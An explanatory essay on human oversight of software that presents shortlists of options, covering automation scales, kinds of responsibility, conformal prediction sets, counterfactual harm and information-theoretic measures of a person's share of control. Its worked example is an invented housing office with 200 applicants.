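# Human oversight of systems that only present options: who answers for the decision

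## What does it mean to oversee a system that only presents options?

An option-presenting system is software that shows a person possible choices without saying which to take. Public bodies and hospitals use such software in automated allocation, where software selects, ranks or filters the candidates for a scarce good or service, such as a flat, a place in care, a donor organ or a benefit payment. The overseer is the person who chooses from, approves or rejects what the system presents. The person affected is the one who gets the good or goes without it.

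Institutions have an obvious reason to like an arrangement in which software sorts the options and a human chooses: if someone complains later, they can name the person who made the choice. Whether that person is responsible for the outcome depends on how much the sorting had already determined the choice, and on what "responsible" means.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long had a vocabulary for how much a machine settles. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and their report gave the field a scale of ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later built a broader model on it. In the wording now common, the scale runs like this:

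| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
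| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the person |

Option-presenting systems sit at levels 2 and 3 of the scale, just below the level where the computer suggests a single answer. These two levels differ more than their closeness on the scale implies, because the overseer sees every candidate at level 2 but only those left after the system has removed some at level 3.

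Level 3 is a common design in programs that help people explore data through charts. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 papers on such programs, and 20 of them describe a system that offers a few options instead of the full range. That count does not show how common shortlists are in housing offices or transplant centres.

In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. The level 2 display gave operators detailed data on missile capabilities and mission requirements, with light filtering. The level 3 display presented the information graphically, and a search algorithm narrowed the possible solutions. They cite preliminary findings from Cummings and Bruni (2005) that military personnel generally agreed the level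 2 display caused too much work, but felt the level 3 display left out detail they needed to understand the problem fully. It is plausible that a shorter list saves overseers effort but leaves them knowing less about what was excluded.

*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) calls the scale influential but contentious, partly because it describes little of how the person and the machine interact. A more important weakness for allocation is that one number cannot describe a system that does several jobs. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, each with its own level. A program can be at level 3 for the decision, since a human picks from a few candidates, and at level 10 for the filtering that produced those candidates, since nobody approved it. Describing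 the whole system as "level 3" would hide the fully automated filtering.

There is also less evidence about this end of the scale than one might expect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identifies a group of studies that tested only levels 4 and 5, where users mostly had to decide whether they agreed with a recommendation. Even within this group, findings conflict on whether experts showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Results from systems that recommend an option may not apply to systems that only list options.

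### Five kinds of output

The levels are too coarse to describe what the overseer sees. Five kinds of output need separate names because each leaves the overseer a different amount of choice.

The least directive kind of output is organised information, which the software gathers and arranges without ranking or rating it. Even this can mislead. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), the investigation found nothing wrong with the software or the hardware. The fault lay in the design of the display that tracked the aircraft, which did not show how fast its altitude was changing. The controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic themselves during combat, and they believed the airliner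 was descending towards the ship when it was climbing away.

A score attaches a number to each candidate or option. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses a "digital tumor board" for breast cancer, a program meant to support the specialists who plan a patient's treatment. It uses the patient's data to calculate a probability for each treatment option (radiation, systemic therapy and surgery). Because the model learned from doctors' past decisions, a high score means roughly that doctors have tended to choose that treatment for similar patients, which is not quite the same as predicting that it will work best.

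An ordered list ranks the options but keeps all of them available. For example, a program may rank the possible diagnoses for a set of symptoms. The doctor can still choose the seventh, though Bleher and Braun expect such rankings to influence both doctors and patients.

A restricted set goes further, because the person cannot choose anything outside it. In the experiment in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), AI support limited participants to one, two, four or six actions. Those with one action felt less autonomous than everyone else, but they decided faster and more accurately. Speed and accuracy did not differ significantly among the other groups. So restriction can improve decisions, at least when the software narrows the options well, but a good result doesn't prove that the person contributed much to it. The scale of automation does not distinguish a restricted set from a shortlist that the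 overseer can set aside, since level 3 covers both.

Finally, a recommendation names one choice to take. The scoping review describes Dupo, a tool for adapting charts to different screens. One part of the program offers several design alternatives, and another recommends a single next step. The labels therefore apply to individual outputs, and one product can produce several kinds. An output can also be hard to classify. Bleher and Braun call the tumor board's numbers "recommendation scores", and when one of three treatments scores far above the others, a busy doctor may read the number as advice.

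### Four things "responsible" can mean

If an overseer picks badly from a list and someone suffers as a result, calling her responsible could mean any of four things.

An officer is causally responsible for an outcome if her act contributed to it, and morally responsible if she deserves praise or blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes moral responsibility from both causation and duty, such as a lawyer's responsibilities to a client. A job description can therefore make an officer "responsible for allocations" without settling whether any particular allocation was her fault.

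Legal responsibility, in the form of liability, is about who caused a harm and who must pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of it: the act caused the harm, the person was at fault because the act made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the kind that the act made likely. The law can also distribute liability by role. In German hospitals, Bleher and Braun explain, the head physician answers in law for the department and the management for staff and equipment, while a patient may still sue the treating doctor personally for malpractice. (When the law treats the preparation of a list as itself a decision is a separate matter.)

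Answerability is an identified person's duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. It is close to what psychologists call social accountability, which Cummings defines as having to explain and justify one's judgments about other people.

Often only some of the four apply to a person. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite she neither foresaw nor could have prevented. A clerk who copies a wrong figure from a forged document helps to cause a bad decision, but few would blame him. A head of department may have to explain to a council committee a decision her staff made while she was on leave.

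Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle already held both: the act must originate in the agent, without outside compulsion, and the agent must be aware of what she is doing or bringing about. Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition, and reports that philosophers usually consider each necessary and the two together sufficient. Writers on computing tend to split the control condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing lists a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) assumes control whenever a program runs correctly, which leaves a causal condition and an epistemic one.

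The two conditions that matter most for overseers are a causal contribution and sufficient knowledge, but a human's freedom can't be taken for granted. A meaningful choice is between at least two acceptable options, made with the knowledge and time to tell them apart and the authority to act on the difference. An officer who has thirty seconds per case, or no authority to reject the whole list, contributes causally to the result without having had such a choice.

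It is harder to say how much knowledge is sufficient. Bleher and Braun point out that even the designers of a machine-learning system may struggle to retrace how it reached an output, which seems to put the condition out of any overseer's reach. But they also cite Alex London's argument that doctors' own judgments, which mix experience, association and causal evidence, can't be reliably explained either, so it makes more sense to ask whether a system has proved accurate. They add that most patients accept a medicine without knowing its biochemistry. This seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests that an overseer doesn't need to understand the algorithm. But to notice a wrongful exclusion, she would need to know whom the system left out in this case and why, and she couldn't learn that from a good record of accuracy across many cases.

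### Diffusion and gap

When several people and a machine share a decision, the result can be responsibility diffusion, where responsibility is spread over several people or bodies so that each carries or feels less of it. There can also be a responsibility gap, where no one can properly be held responsible for a harmful outcome.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the difference with a clemency case. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if the clemency board and the governor both support clemency. In this case the board votes first and refuses, the prisoner is executed, and a DNA test later proves him innocent. Jiang and Naumov count someone as responsible only if that person could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. The board could not, because the governor might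 have refused clemency anyway. The governor could not either, because the governor cannot overrule the board's refusal. Nobody is responsible under this test, so the case is a responsibility gap.

In a version with one rule changed, support from either body is enough to save the prisoner. If both refuse, both are responsible, because each could have prevented the death alone. Responsibility is diffused in this case because each can blame the other.

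The gap in the first version depends on a demanding test. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge a rival view on which the board is responsible because its refusal guaranteed the death, and many readers will find that more natural. Philosophers and computer scientists have also built formal measures of responsibility, which give different answers again. Some deny that technology creates gaps at all. Bleher and Braun cite Daniel Tigard, who argues that people routinely assign responsibility in messy situations, as the law does with pet owners. Bleher and Braun take a position in between. They argue that a gap results when an institution manages the diffusion of responsibility badly, and that the institution can prevent one by settling early who is responsible for what.

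Responsibility can also diffuse psychologically, even when it is clearly assigned. People feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group, and Cummings thinks a computer interface probably becomes another member of the group, to which users can shift some of the responsibility. She calls the resulting distance between people and their actions a "moral buffer". She also quotes Sheridan's 1983 warning that even when people only process information with a system, they "may feel that the machine is in complete control" and disclaim accountability for errors. In 2006 this was still largely a hypothesis, and Cummings called for more research.

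### One flat, 200 applicants

In this invented example, a city housing office has one vacant flat and 200 eligible applicants. The office's software shows a housing officer four files, in no particular order and with no recommendation. She cannot open the other 196. She reads the four carefully, picks one, and signs the letter.

In the terms above, the four files are a restricted set, and the software operates at level 3 for the decision. It operates at level 10 for the filtering, because it removed 98% of the applicants and no person reviewed the removal.

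Several people had shaped the result before she looked:

- The policy-maker decided which needs count, and that a medical condition outweighs years on the waiting list.
- The developer turned that policy into code and had to settle points on which it was silent, such as how to separate applicants with equal need.
- The manager set the list length at four because officers were falling behind. At ten, a different household might have the flat.
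- The data clerk typed in the applications and recorded one family of five as a family of two. That family never reached the list.

None of them chose the tenant, and perhaps none did anything that looked like deciding who gets a home. The officer did choose, and there are serious reasons to hold her responsible. Nobody forced her, she had real alternatives, and the flat would have stayed empty without her signature. She is also the easiest person for a disappointed applicant to find. But her choice explains only why one household got the flat ahead of three others, not why the family of five went without, and she had no way of knowing that the family existed.

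The office's procedure makes no such distinction. It is based on the claim that whoever makes the final choice is responsible for the result, and that claim needs testing.

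## How does a list of options steer the choice when nothing is recommended?

Suppose the housing officer with the four files always follows her own rule of giving the flat to the applicant on her screen who has waited longest. The software recommends no one, but who gets the flat still depends heavily on how it picked the four.

### One rule, three different tenants

The table shows nine of the 200 applicants in this invented office. Applicant I has waited longer than anyone else on the register.

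| Applicant | Years waiting | Rank by medical need | Rank by predicted tenancy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 140 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 95 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 171 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 62 |
| E | 4 | 88 | 1 |
| F | 9 | 120 | 2 |
| G | 5 | 61 | 3 |
| H | 7 | 154 | 4 |
| I | 14 | 9 | 33 |

If the software selects the four applicants with the greatest medical need, the officer sees A, B, C and D, and houses B. If it selects by predicted tenancy success (how likely a household is to pay the rent and keep the flat), she sees E, F, G and H, and houses F. Both times she can truthfully say that she chose by waiting time, even though applicant I, who has waited 14 years, is on neither list.

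Now suppose the manager lengthens the medical list from four files to ten. Applicant I appears in ninth place and gets the flat.

The length of the list therefore determines how much the officer's own criterion, waiting time, affects the choice. It has no effect when the list contains one file, and it alone decides the choice when the list contains all 200. Between these extremes, its influence grows slowly. If waiting time is unrelated to the software's ranking, the longest-waiting applicant has a 2% chance of appearing on a list of four, 5% on a list of ten and 25% on a list of fifty. An officer with four files is mostly choosing among people the software selected for some other reason, so her own priority is little more than a tie-breaker.

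Suppose households with irregular incomes score badly on predicted tenancy success. They would rarely reach the officer's screen, so her decisions would disadvantage them even though she never looked at anyone's income. An auditor who looked only at her choices would find a consistent and defensible rule. To notice the disadvantage, the auditor would have to compare the four files she saw with the other 196.

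### Order, missing facts and the way out

The office shows its files in no particular order, but one still has to come first. If an officer reads from the top and stops at the first acceptable household, the household at the top has a large advantage.

The order of a list can influence even professionals who have every reason to choose well. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) studied the weekly email in which the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, announces its new working papers. The papers were listed in effectively random order, yet the first was about 30% more likely to attract views, downloads and citations. Citations come mostly from researchers, so expertise did not remove the effect. The effect may well be smaller for an officer who reads four files with care, since people skim an email more casually than they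 allocate a home. Shuffling the files for each vacancy would at least stop the same sort of applicant from benefiting every time, though whoever came first would still benefit by chance.

The facts shown about each option also affect the choice. The officer can apply her rule only if the screen shows waiting times. If the designers replace that column with the number of children, she has to find another rule, and B may lose the flat to A.

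A further problem arises if the screen shows the officer only facts the software has already used. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that people often justify keeping a human in the process by assuming that she knows something the model does not. A doctor may notice a patient's attitude, or a judge a defendant's remorse, neither of which is in the record. Where the human has no such extra information, they argue, we should expect automation to make the best decisions, because a model trained on the same kind of cases uses the shared information more efficiently. This suggests that an officer who never meets the applicants and reads only a summary of the software's inputs is poorly placed to improve on its selection.

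How much a "none of these" button protects against a bad shortlist depends on what the overseer knows about the options left off it. Hullman and colleagues describe an earlier image-labelling study in which some people reported forming their own judgment first and then checking whether the list contained it, while others reported considering only the listed options. The first approach works for a doctor, who can name a diagnosis that is missing from her screen. The housing officer can't use it. She might reject all four files because they look weak, but never because she has a better candidate in mind.

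### Lists with a known failure rate

Most offices that use shortlists do not know how often the list leaves out the right option. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a program's output into a set of candidate answers, lets designers choose that rate in advance. Researchers have used it to build restricted sets of options and have tested them on thousands of people.

Take a program that sorts photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph $x$ it gives every label $y$ a number $f_y(x)$ between 0 and 1, and a higher number indicates a better match. The conformal score reverses this, so that a low score indicates a good match:

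$$s(x,y) = 1 - f_y(x)$$

The designers set aside $m$ photographs whose right labels they already know, called the calibration set, and compute the score of the right label for each one. They then pick an error rate $\alpha$ and look for a threshold $\hat{q}_\alpha$, the calibration quantile. To find it, they sort the $m$ scores from low to high and take the one in position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new photograph, the list contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold:

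$$C_\alpha(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}_\alpha \,\}$$

With 99 calibration photographs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose that score is 0.80. If the program gives a new photograph 0.55 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for bear, the conformal scores are 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. Bear's score is above the threshold, so the person sees a list with cat and dog but not bear.

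Why this works is fairly simple. As long as the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration photographs, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred scores. It therefore has 95 chances in 100 of falling within the threshold. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, state the general guarantee, which statisticians call coverage:

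$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C_\alpha(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{m+1}$$

Here $Y$ is the right answer. Over 1,000 cases with $\alpha = 0.05$, it will be absent from about 50 lists. A person who must choose from the list will get those 50 cases wrong, however good she is, and even a perfect judge could not score above about 95%. (An empty list can be an exception, if the designers then let her choose from all the labels.)

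Designers accept that a list will sometimes omit the right answer, because lists that omit it less often must be longer, and people find it harder to choose well from longer lists. At an error rate of $\alpha = 0$, the list contains every option, so it gives the person no help.

The 95% is an average, and Hullman and colleagues warn that it is sometimes misread, even in published research, as a guarantee about the individual case. Coverage can also differ a lot between kinds of case. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cases come from one group and 100 from another, and the lists omit the right answer 27 times in the first group and 23 times in the second. Coverage is exactly 95% overall but only 77% in the smaller group. Some newer versions of the method guarantee coverage within groups that the designers name beforehand, but they need more data. No version of the basic guarantee holds if new cases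 stop resembling the calibration cases, as they might after the eligibility rules change.

The threshold also selects labels by how well they match, regardless of how bad it would be to overlook them. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma does much more harm. If melanoma narrowly misses the threshold and the doctor can choose only from the list, she can't follow it up.

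De Toni and colleagues show that leaving the most likely answer off a list can help a person choose correctly. Lists built by conformal prediction always include that answer unless they are empty. In the paper's example, there are three possible answers, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The person never confuses the second with the third, but she often mistakes either of them for the first, and when the first is correct she can only guess. She is right 49% of the time when given all three options, but 60% of the time when given only the second and third, since she then makes no mistakes when either is correct.

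The most accurate list in this example leaves out the likeliest answer, which guarantees an error in the 40% of cases where that answer is correct. A designer who cared only about average accuracy would be right to build this list, but a patient whose correct diagnosis was left out would disagree. De Toni and colleagues also prove that finding the best list is computationally intractable in general, though a simple procedure that adds one label at a time came close in their simulations.

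### Does it help to forbid other answers?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people do better when they can also answer from outside a restricted set, and found that they do not. The added freedom could have prevented some errors that a restricted set forces, since people could follow the list when it looked right and ignore it when it didn't.

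The researchers recruited 2,751 people online, who made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 photographs of things such as clocks, boats and bears, with enough visual noise added to make them hard to recognise. In the strict version of the system, people could choose only from the labels on the list. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let them pick any of the remaining labels. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the program alone 84.8%. People were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one at every competitive setting of $\alpha$.

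Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez examined the lenient version's errors to find the reason. People sometimes supplied the right answer when the list lacked it, but more often they answered wrongly when the list contained it. This suggests that the freedom to answer from outside the list lowered accuracy, but it doesn't fully isolate that effect, because some of the wrong answers must have come from picking the wrong label on the list, which the strict version also permits. The difference in overall accuracy holds whether or not this explanation is right.

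To decide how long the lists should be, the researchers used a method that tries different values of $\alpha$ on real people and gradually discards the ones that do worse. It learns quickly because it uses each answer to infer how the person would have done with other lists. If someone picks the right label from a list of six, the method assumes that she would also have picked it from a shorter list that contained it. If she fails with a short list, it assumes that she would have failed with a longer one too. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because the same person can't make the same decision afresh with two different lists. But on average, except on easy photographs, people were more accurate with shorter lists that included the right answer, which fits the assumption.

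This is a much better basis for setting a list's length than the housing office's backlog. It also requires someone to find out afterwards whether each choice was correct.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a separate, preregistered trial of how people treat a list they are free to ignore. The researchers assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: recognising objects photographed from odd angles, judging the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some participants got no help, some got a list of exactly three labels, and some got a conformal list, whose length varied with the program's uncertainty. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. The researchers hid the program's ranking and scores so that neither could influence the choice.

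The variable lists led to higher accuracy than the fixed lists of three on all three tasks. They were shorter on average (between 1.7 and 2.5 labels), and their length was informative, since a short list meant that the program had found few plausible answers. In a follow-up on the emotion task, the researchers lengthened the variable lists from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77, and accuracy was 56.9% instead of 59.1%. They don't claim that this difference is statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as the results with photographs.

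An average of 1.7 also means that many of the lists held a single label. A single label leaves no choice if the person must pick from the list, and it is hard to tell apart from a recommendation even if the list is only advisory.

Participants in this trial could always answer from outside the list, but those with conformal lists chose from them 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks. The researchers had told them how often the lists contained the right answer, and they used the lists at almost identical rates, so this was not necessarily blind obedience. But a person can depart from a list at the right rate and still do so in the wrong cases. On the object task, the program was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people with its lists tended to do worse on these objects than people without help. An institution can therefore make a list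 optional and still have it determine nearly every outcome.

### Choosing which fire to put out

Labelling a photograph is a single decision, but housing officers and transplant teams make long series of decisions, each of which changes what is available for the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested restricted sets of options on a task of this kind, a game in which players fight a forest fire.

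The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player picks one burning tile to put out, and then the fire may spread to healthy tiles nearby. An AI agent, a neural network trained on the game, rates every possible action. The system then greys out some of the burning tiles, and the player can choose only among the rest.

A number called $\varepsilon$ determines how many remain. The system rescales the agent's ratings so that the best action has a rating of 1 and the worst 0. It always keeps the best action, written $a_{(1)}$, and keeps any other action $a$ in situation $s$ that satisfies

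$$\tilde{q}(s,a) + W \;\ge\; \tilde{q}(s,a_{(1)}) - \varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde{q}$ is the rescaled rating and $W$ is a small random boost that makes it easier to search for the best $\varepsilon$. Ignoring the boost, suppose five burning tiles have ratings of 1.00, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60 and 0. The player may choose among the first three tiles when $\varepsilon = 0.10$, only the first when $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and all five when $\varepsilon = 1$. The same $\varepsilon$ gives a long list when several actions are nearly as good as the best, and a short one when one action is clearly better than the rest.

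In all, 1,600 people played 16,000 games. At the best setting, with $\varepsilon$ near 0.1, supported players scored 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the AI agent alone. The score counts the tiles that catch fire, so for every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, supported players lost about 70 and the agent about 72.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent. Setting $\varepsilon$ close to 0 amounts to the agent playing alone, and setting it to 1 amounts to the person playing alone, so the best value in between was guaranteed to do at least as well on average as either. It was not guaranteed to beat both, but it did, and its small advantage over the agent was statistically significant. People seem to have contributed a little by choosing among the actions that the agent rated as nearly equal.

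Straitouri and colleagues call this a toy game and say that their method would need to be extended to account for safety and fairness in high-stakes uses. The photograph study is similarly limited because none of its participants were specialists in the task. In both studies, the scorer knew exactly what counted as success.

### Cases the person would have got right alone

A list of options can raise average accuracy and still make the outcome worse for some people. Suppose a doctor working unaided would diagnose 760 of 1,000 patients correctly. A restricted set of diagnoses helps her get 140 more cases right, but it also causes 30 wrong diagnoses, because it omits the correct answer in cases she would have got right alone. Her total still rises to 870.

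Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define such cases as counterfactual harm: the person succeeded alone but would have failed with the system. If shorter lists never make the right answer harder to find, as the earlier photograph study also assumed, this happens only when the person's unaided answer was correct and the list omits it. In symbols, with $\hat{y}$ for the unaided answer and $C(x)$ for the list, the harm in a case is

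$$h = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \hat{y} = y \ \text{ and } \ y \notin C(x), \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

This lets designers use decisions that people have already made without help to estimate the harm before anyone uses the system on a real case. Under a weaker assumption, which experiments can check, designers can calculate only upper and lower limits on the harm, and Straitouri and colleagues found that these limits were often far apart.

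The researchers applied the measure to two sets of human answers about noisy photographs, one from the study with the strict and lenient versions. Every system that removed any options caused some harm. There was also a trade-off between accuracy and harm. When the researchers set a limit of one harmed case in 100, the most accurate settings exceeded it.

In the 50 cases out of 1,000 where a 95% list lacks the answer, people choosing without the list would have got 38 right if they did as well as unaided participants did on average in the photograph study. The true number is probably lower, because Cresswell and colleagues found that people tended to struggle with the same examples as the program. Still, a person would have avoided some of the errors that the list forces.

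One response is that this accounting includes the 30 patients who lose but leaves out the 140 who gain. A hospital that refused the system to spare the 30 would leave the 140 with wrong diagnoses. This reply seems strong if nobody can tell in advance who will gain and who will lose, since each patient then has a better chance of a correct diagnosis with the system. It is much weaker if the losses fall mainly on one group of patients, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the average could leave large disparities between groups. They also treat every wrong answer as equally harmful, which is reasonable for classifying photographs of cats but not when a wrong answer could mean a missed cancer.

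### When no answer is the right one

All of these gains in accuracy could be measured only because someone could eventually establish the right answer, such as that the photograph showed a bear. For the flat with 200 eligible applicants, there may be no right answer, only disagreement about whether illness, waiting time or the tenancy's chance of success should count most.

This is a particular obstacle to conformal prediction, which needs calibration cases with known answers. An office could treat past officers' choices of household as the answers. A 95% guarantee would then mean that the list usually contains the household earlier officers would have picked, and if those officers were unfair to large families, an unfair list would satisfy the guarantee. The office could instead use the outcomes of tenancies, but it knows those only for people it has housed. Since many of the 200 might make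 good tenants, a successful tenancy also doesn't show that the right household got the flat. Hullman and colleagues object more generally to judging a decision by how it turned out, because a choice can be reasonable given what the person knew and still end badly.

Some questions within an allocation have factual answers, such as whether an applicant uses a wheelchair or whether a donated kidney is compatible with a given patient. A tested list could help someone answer these correctly. Which of several compatible patients should receive the kidney is a different sort of question, and a system's excellent record on the factual questions would not be evidence that it handles this one well.

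An applicant whom the software leaves off a housing office's list loses the flat, even if nobody has made an error, whereas leaving "dog" off a list of labels matters only if the person then misreads the photograph. The finding that people do better with fewer options is probably the best-supported result in these studies, but it therefore gives a housing office little reason to show four files instead of ten.

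The dependence of the choice on the list does carry over. This needs no experiment, because an overseer cannot choose a household that she cannot see. The $\varepsilon$ rule might be useful for a related reason. If the fifth applicant scored almost as well as the fourth, a list of exactly four would hide the near tie, while a list of everyone within a set distance of the top score would show it. The software's criterion would still determine what counts as a near tie, and the overseer may not share that criterion.

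An office could measure how much its list changes the result without deciding what the right result is. For a sample of vacancies, officers who had not seen the shortlist would read all 200 files and choose a household, and the office would count how often that household was missing from the list. This test uses the idea behind counterfactual harm but does not require the unaided choice to be correct. If the household was missing in 60% of the sample, the filter would be changing most allocations. The office would need other grounds to argue whether the officers or the software had chosen better.

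## How much responsibility stays with the person who picks from the list?

The housing officer chooses only from the four files that the filter selects. How much responsibility stays with her depends on whether one measures her control over the result, how responsible she feels, or how much other people blame her. Researchers have studied all three measures, which often lead to different conclusions.

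### Control, measured in bits

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's control with entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain an outcome is. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an even choice among four things has two, because two yes-or-no questions settle it. For an outcome $Z$ whose possible values $z$ have probabilities $p(z)$,

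$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

The person's share of control is the uncertainty that would remain for an observer who knew everything inside the software, divided by the total uncertainty:

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_m,\,Y_a,\,Y_s)}{H(Z)}$$

Here $Z$ is the action that someone carries out, $Y_1,\dots,Y_m$ are the facts the software has collected, $Y_a$ is its analysis of them, and $Y_s$ is what it selects. The person's share of responsibility is 0 if these variables completely determine $Z$ and 1 if $Z$ is independent of them. The model contains no other source of uncertainty, so whatever these variables don't determine must come from the person.

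Suppose that, over many vacancies, each of the 200 applicants is equally likely to get a flat. The total uncertainty is then $\log_2 200$, or 7.64 bits. Once the software has produced a list of four, at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits remain, so the officer resolves at most 2/7.64, or 26%, of the uncertainty. Her share can be this large even though the filter removed 98% of the applicants, because each bit corresponds to halving the list. Getting from 200 names to four takes between five and six halvings, and getting from four to one takes two more. With a list of ten files, her share could reach 43%.

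Her actual share also depends on how she uses the list:

| How the officer picks from the four files | Uncertainty left (bits) | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.00 | 26% |
| The first file 85% of the time, each other file 5% | 0.85 | 11% |
| Always the longest wait, using data the software holds | 0 | 0% |

The ratio measures influence, and an officer who picks names out of a hat gets the full 26%, so a high share is no evidence of judgement. An officer who consistently applies a fair rule, by always housing the applicant who has waited longest, gets a share of zero because anyone with access to the software's data could predict her choice every time.

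Douer and Meyer argue, with some reason, that people have significant comparative responsibility only when they contribute something the system lacks, such as an independent source of information or a better ability to choose. An officer who phones the applicants and learns that one of them has just lost a carer makes such a contribution. If an officer just goes by waiting time, a program could apply her rule and the same people would get flats. Still, it seems wrong to conclude that she has no influence, because she chose the rule, and other households would have a home if she had chosen family size instead. Douer and Meyer's responsibility ratio can't reflect a choice that she makes once and then sticks to.

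The ratio also doesn't show when the software permanently excludes people. Suppose the filter keeps the 100 households with irregular incomes off every list. Only the other 100 can ever get a flat, so the total uncertainty falls to 6.64 bits and the officer's maximum share rises to 30%. She would appear to have more control because the software had permanently excluded half the register. An office that used the ratio to check whether its staff still had meaningful influence over decisions would need to count the excluded households separately.

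The other 74% reflects the work of whoever wrote the policy, turned it into code and set the length of the list. The ratio doesn't divide this share among them, and a program can't bear any of it in a moral sense. Douer and Meyer also note that the calculation assumes the person and the system behave in a stable way over time, ignores how long the person has to decide, and needs enough past cases to estimate the probabilities.

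The model's main application is a weapon system that classifies each object it detects as a target or as something that merely resembles one, then leaves a human operator to decide whether to engage. The operator can always override the classification, but when the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%. When the system is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. In the model, these results are the same whether the operator must approve each engagement or can only stop it.

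The human's share of responsibility is much larger if the operator and the designers disagree about which errors matter most. With a system three times as sensitive as the human, the human's share is under 10% when their priorities match, but 40% to 50% when their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. A rational operator then relies less on the system, despite its greater sensitivity. All these figures assume that the operator is rational and knows exactly how accurate the system is. They do suggest that an overseer with less skill than the system can still contribute to the decision through her values.

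### Judging one decision instead of an average

The ratio describes a long run of decisions, so it is little use for judging a single bad one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with such a case. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported losses of over $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry later revealed that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. It is unclear whether this was fair, because fraud-detection systems produce many false alarms and ignoring one is not obviously negligent.

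For single events, Douer and Meyer separate what the person contributed to the information from how reasonable her action was. The measure for information starts from her beliefs about the situation, $x_a$, which she forms from everything she knows. Let $d_S$ be the distance between these beliefs and the ones she would form from the system alone, and $d_H$ their distance from the ones she would form from her own observations alone. Her contribution to the information is then

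$$\frac{d_S}{d_S + d_H}$$

If the officer knows only what is on her screen, her beliefs are exactly those the system alone would produce. The numerator is therefore zero, which means she contributes none of the information.

The measure for the action compares the option she took, $x_s$, with the best one open to her, $x_s^*$. $U$ is the benefit she could expect from each, given what she knew:

$$\text{Rsnble}(x_s) = \frac{e^{\,U(x_s \mid x_a)}}{e^{\,U(x_s^* \mid x_a)}}$$

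The value is 1 if she took the best option. If the best option had an expected benefit of 3 and hers had 2, the value is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. A small shortfall counts as nearly reasonable, which is sensible because people can't be expected to detect tiny differences.

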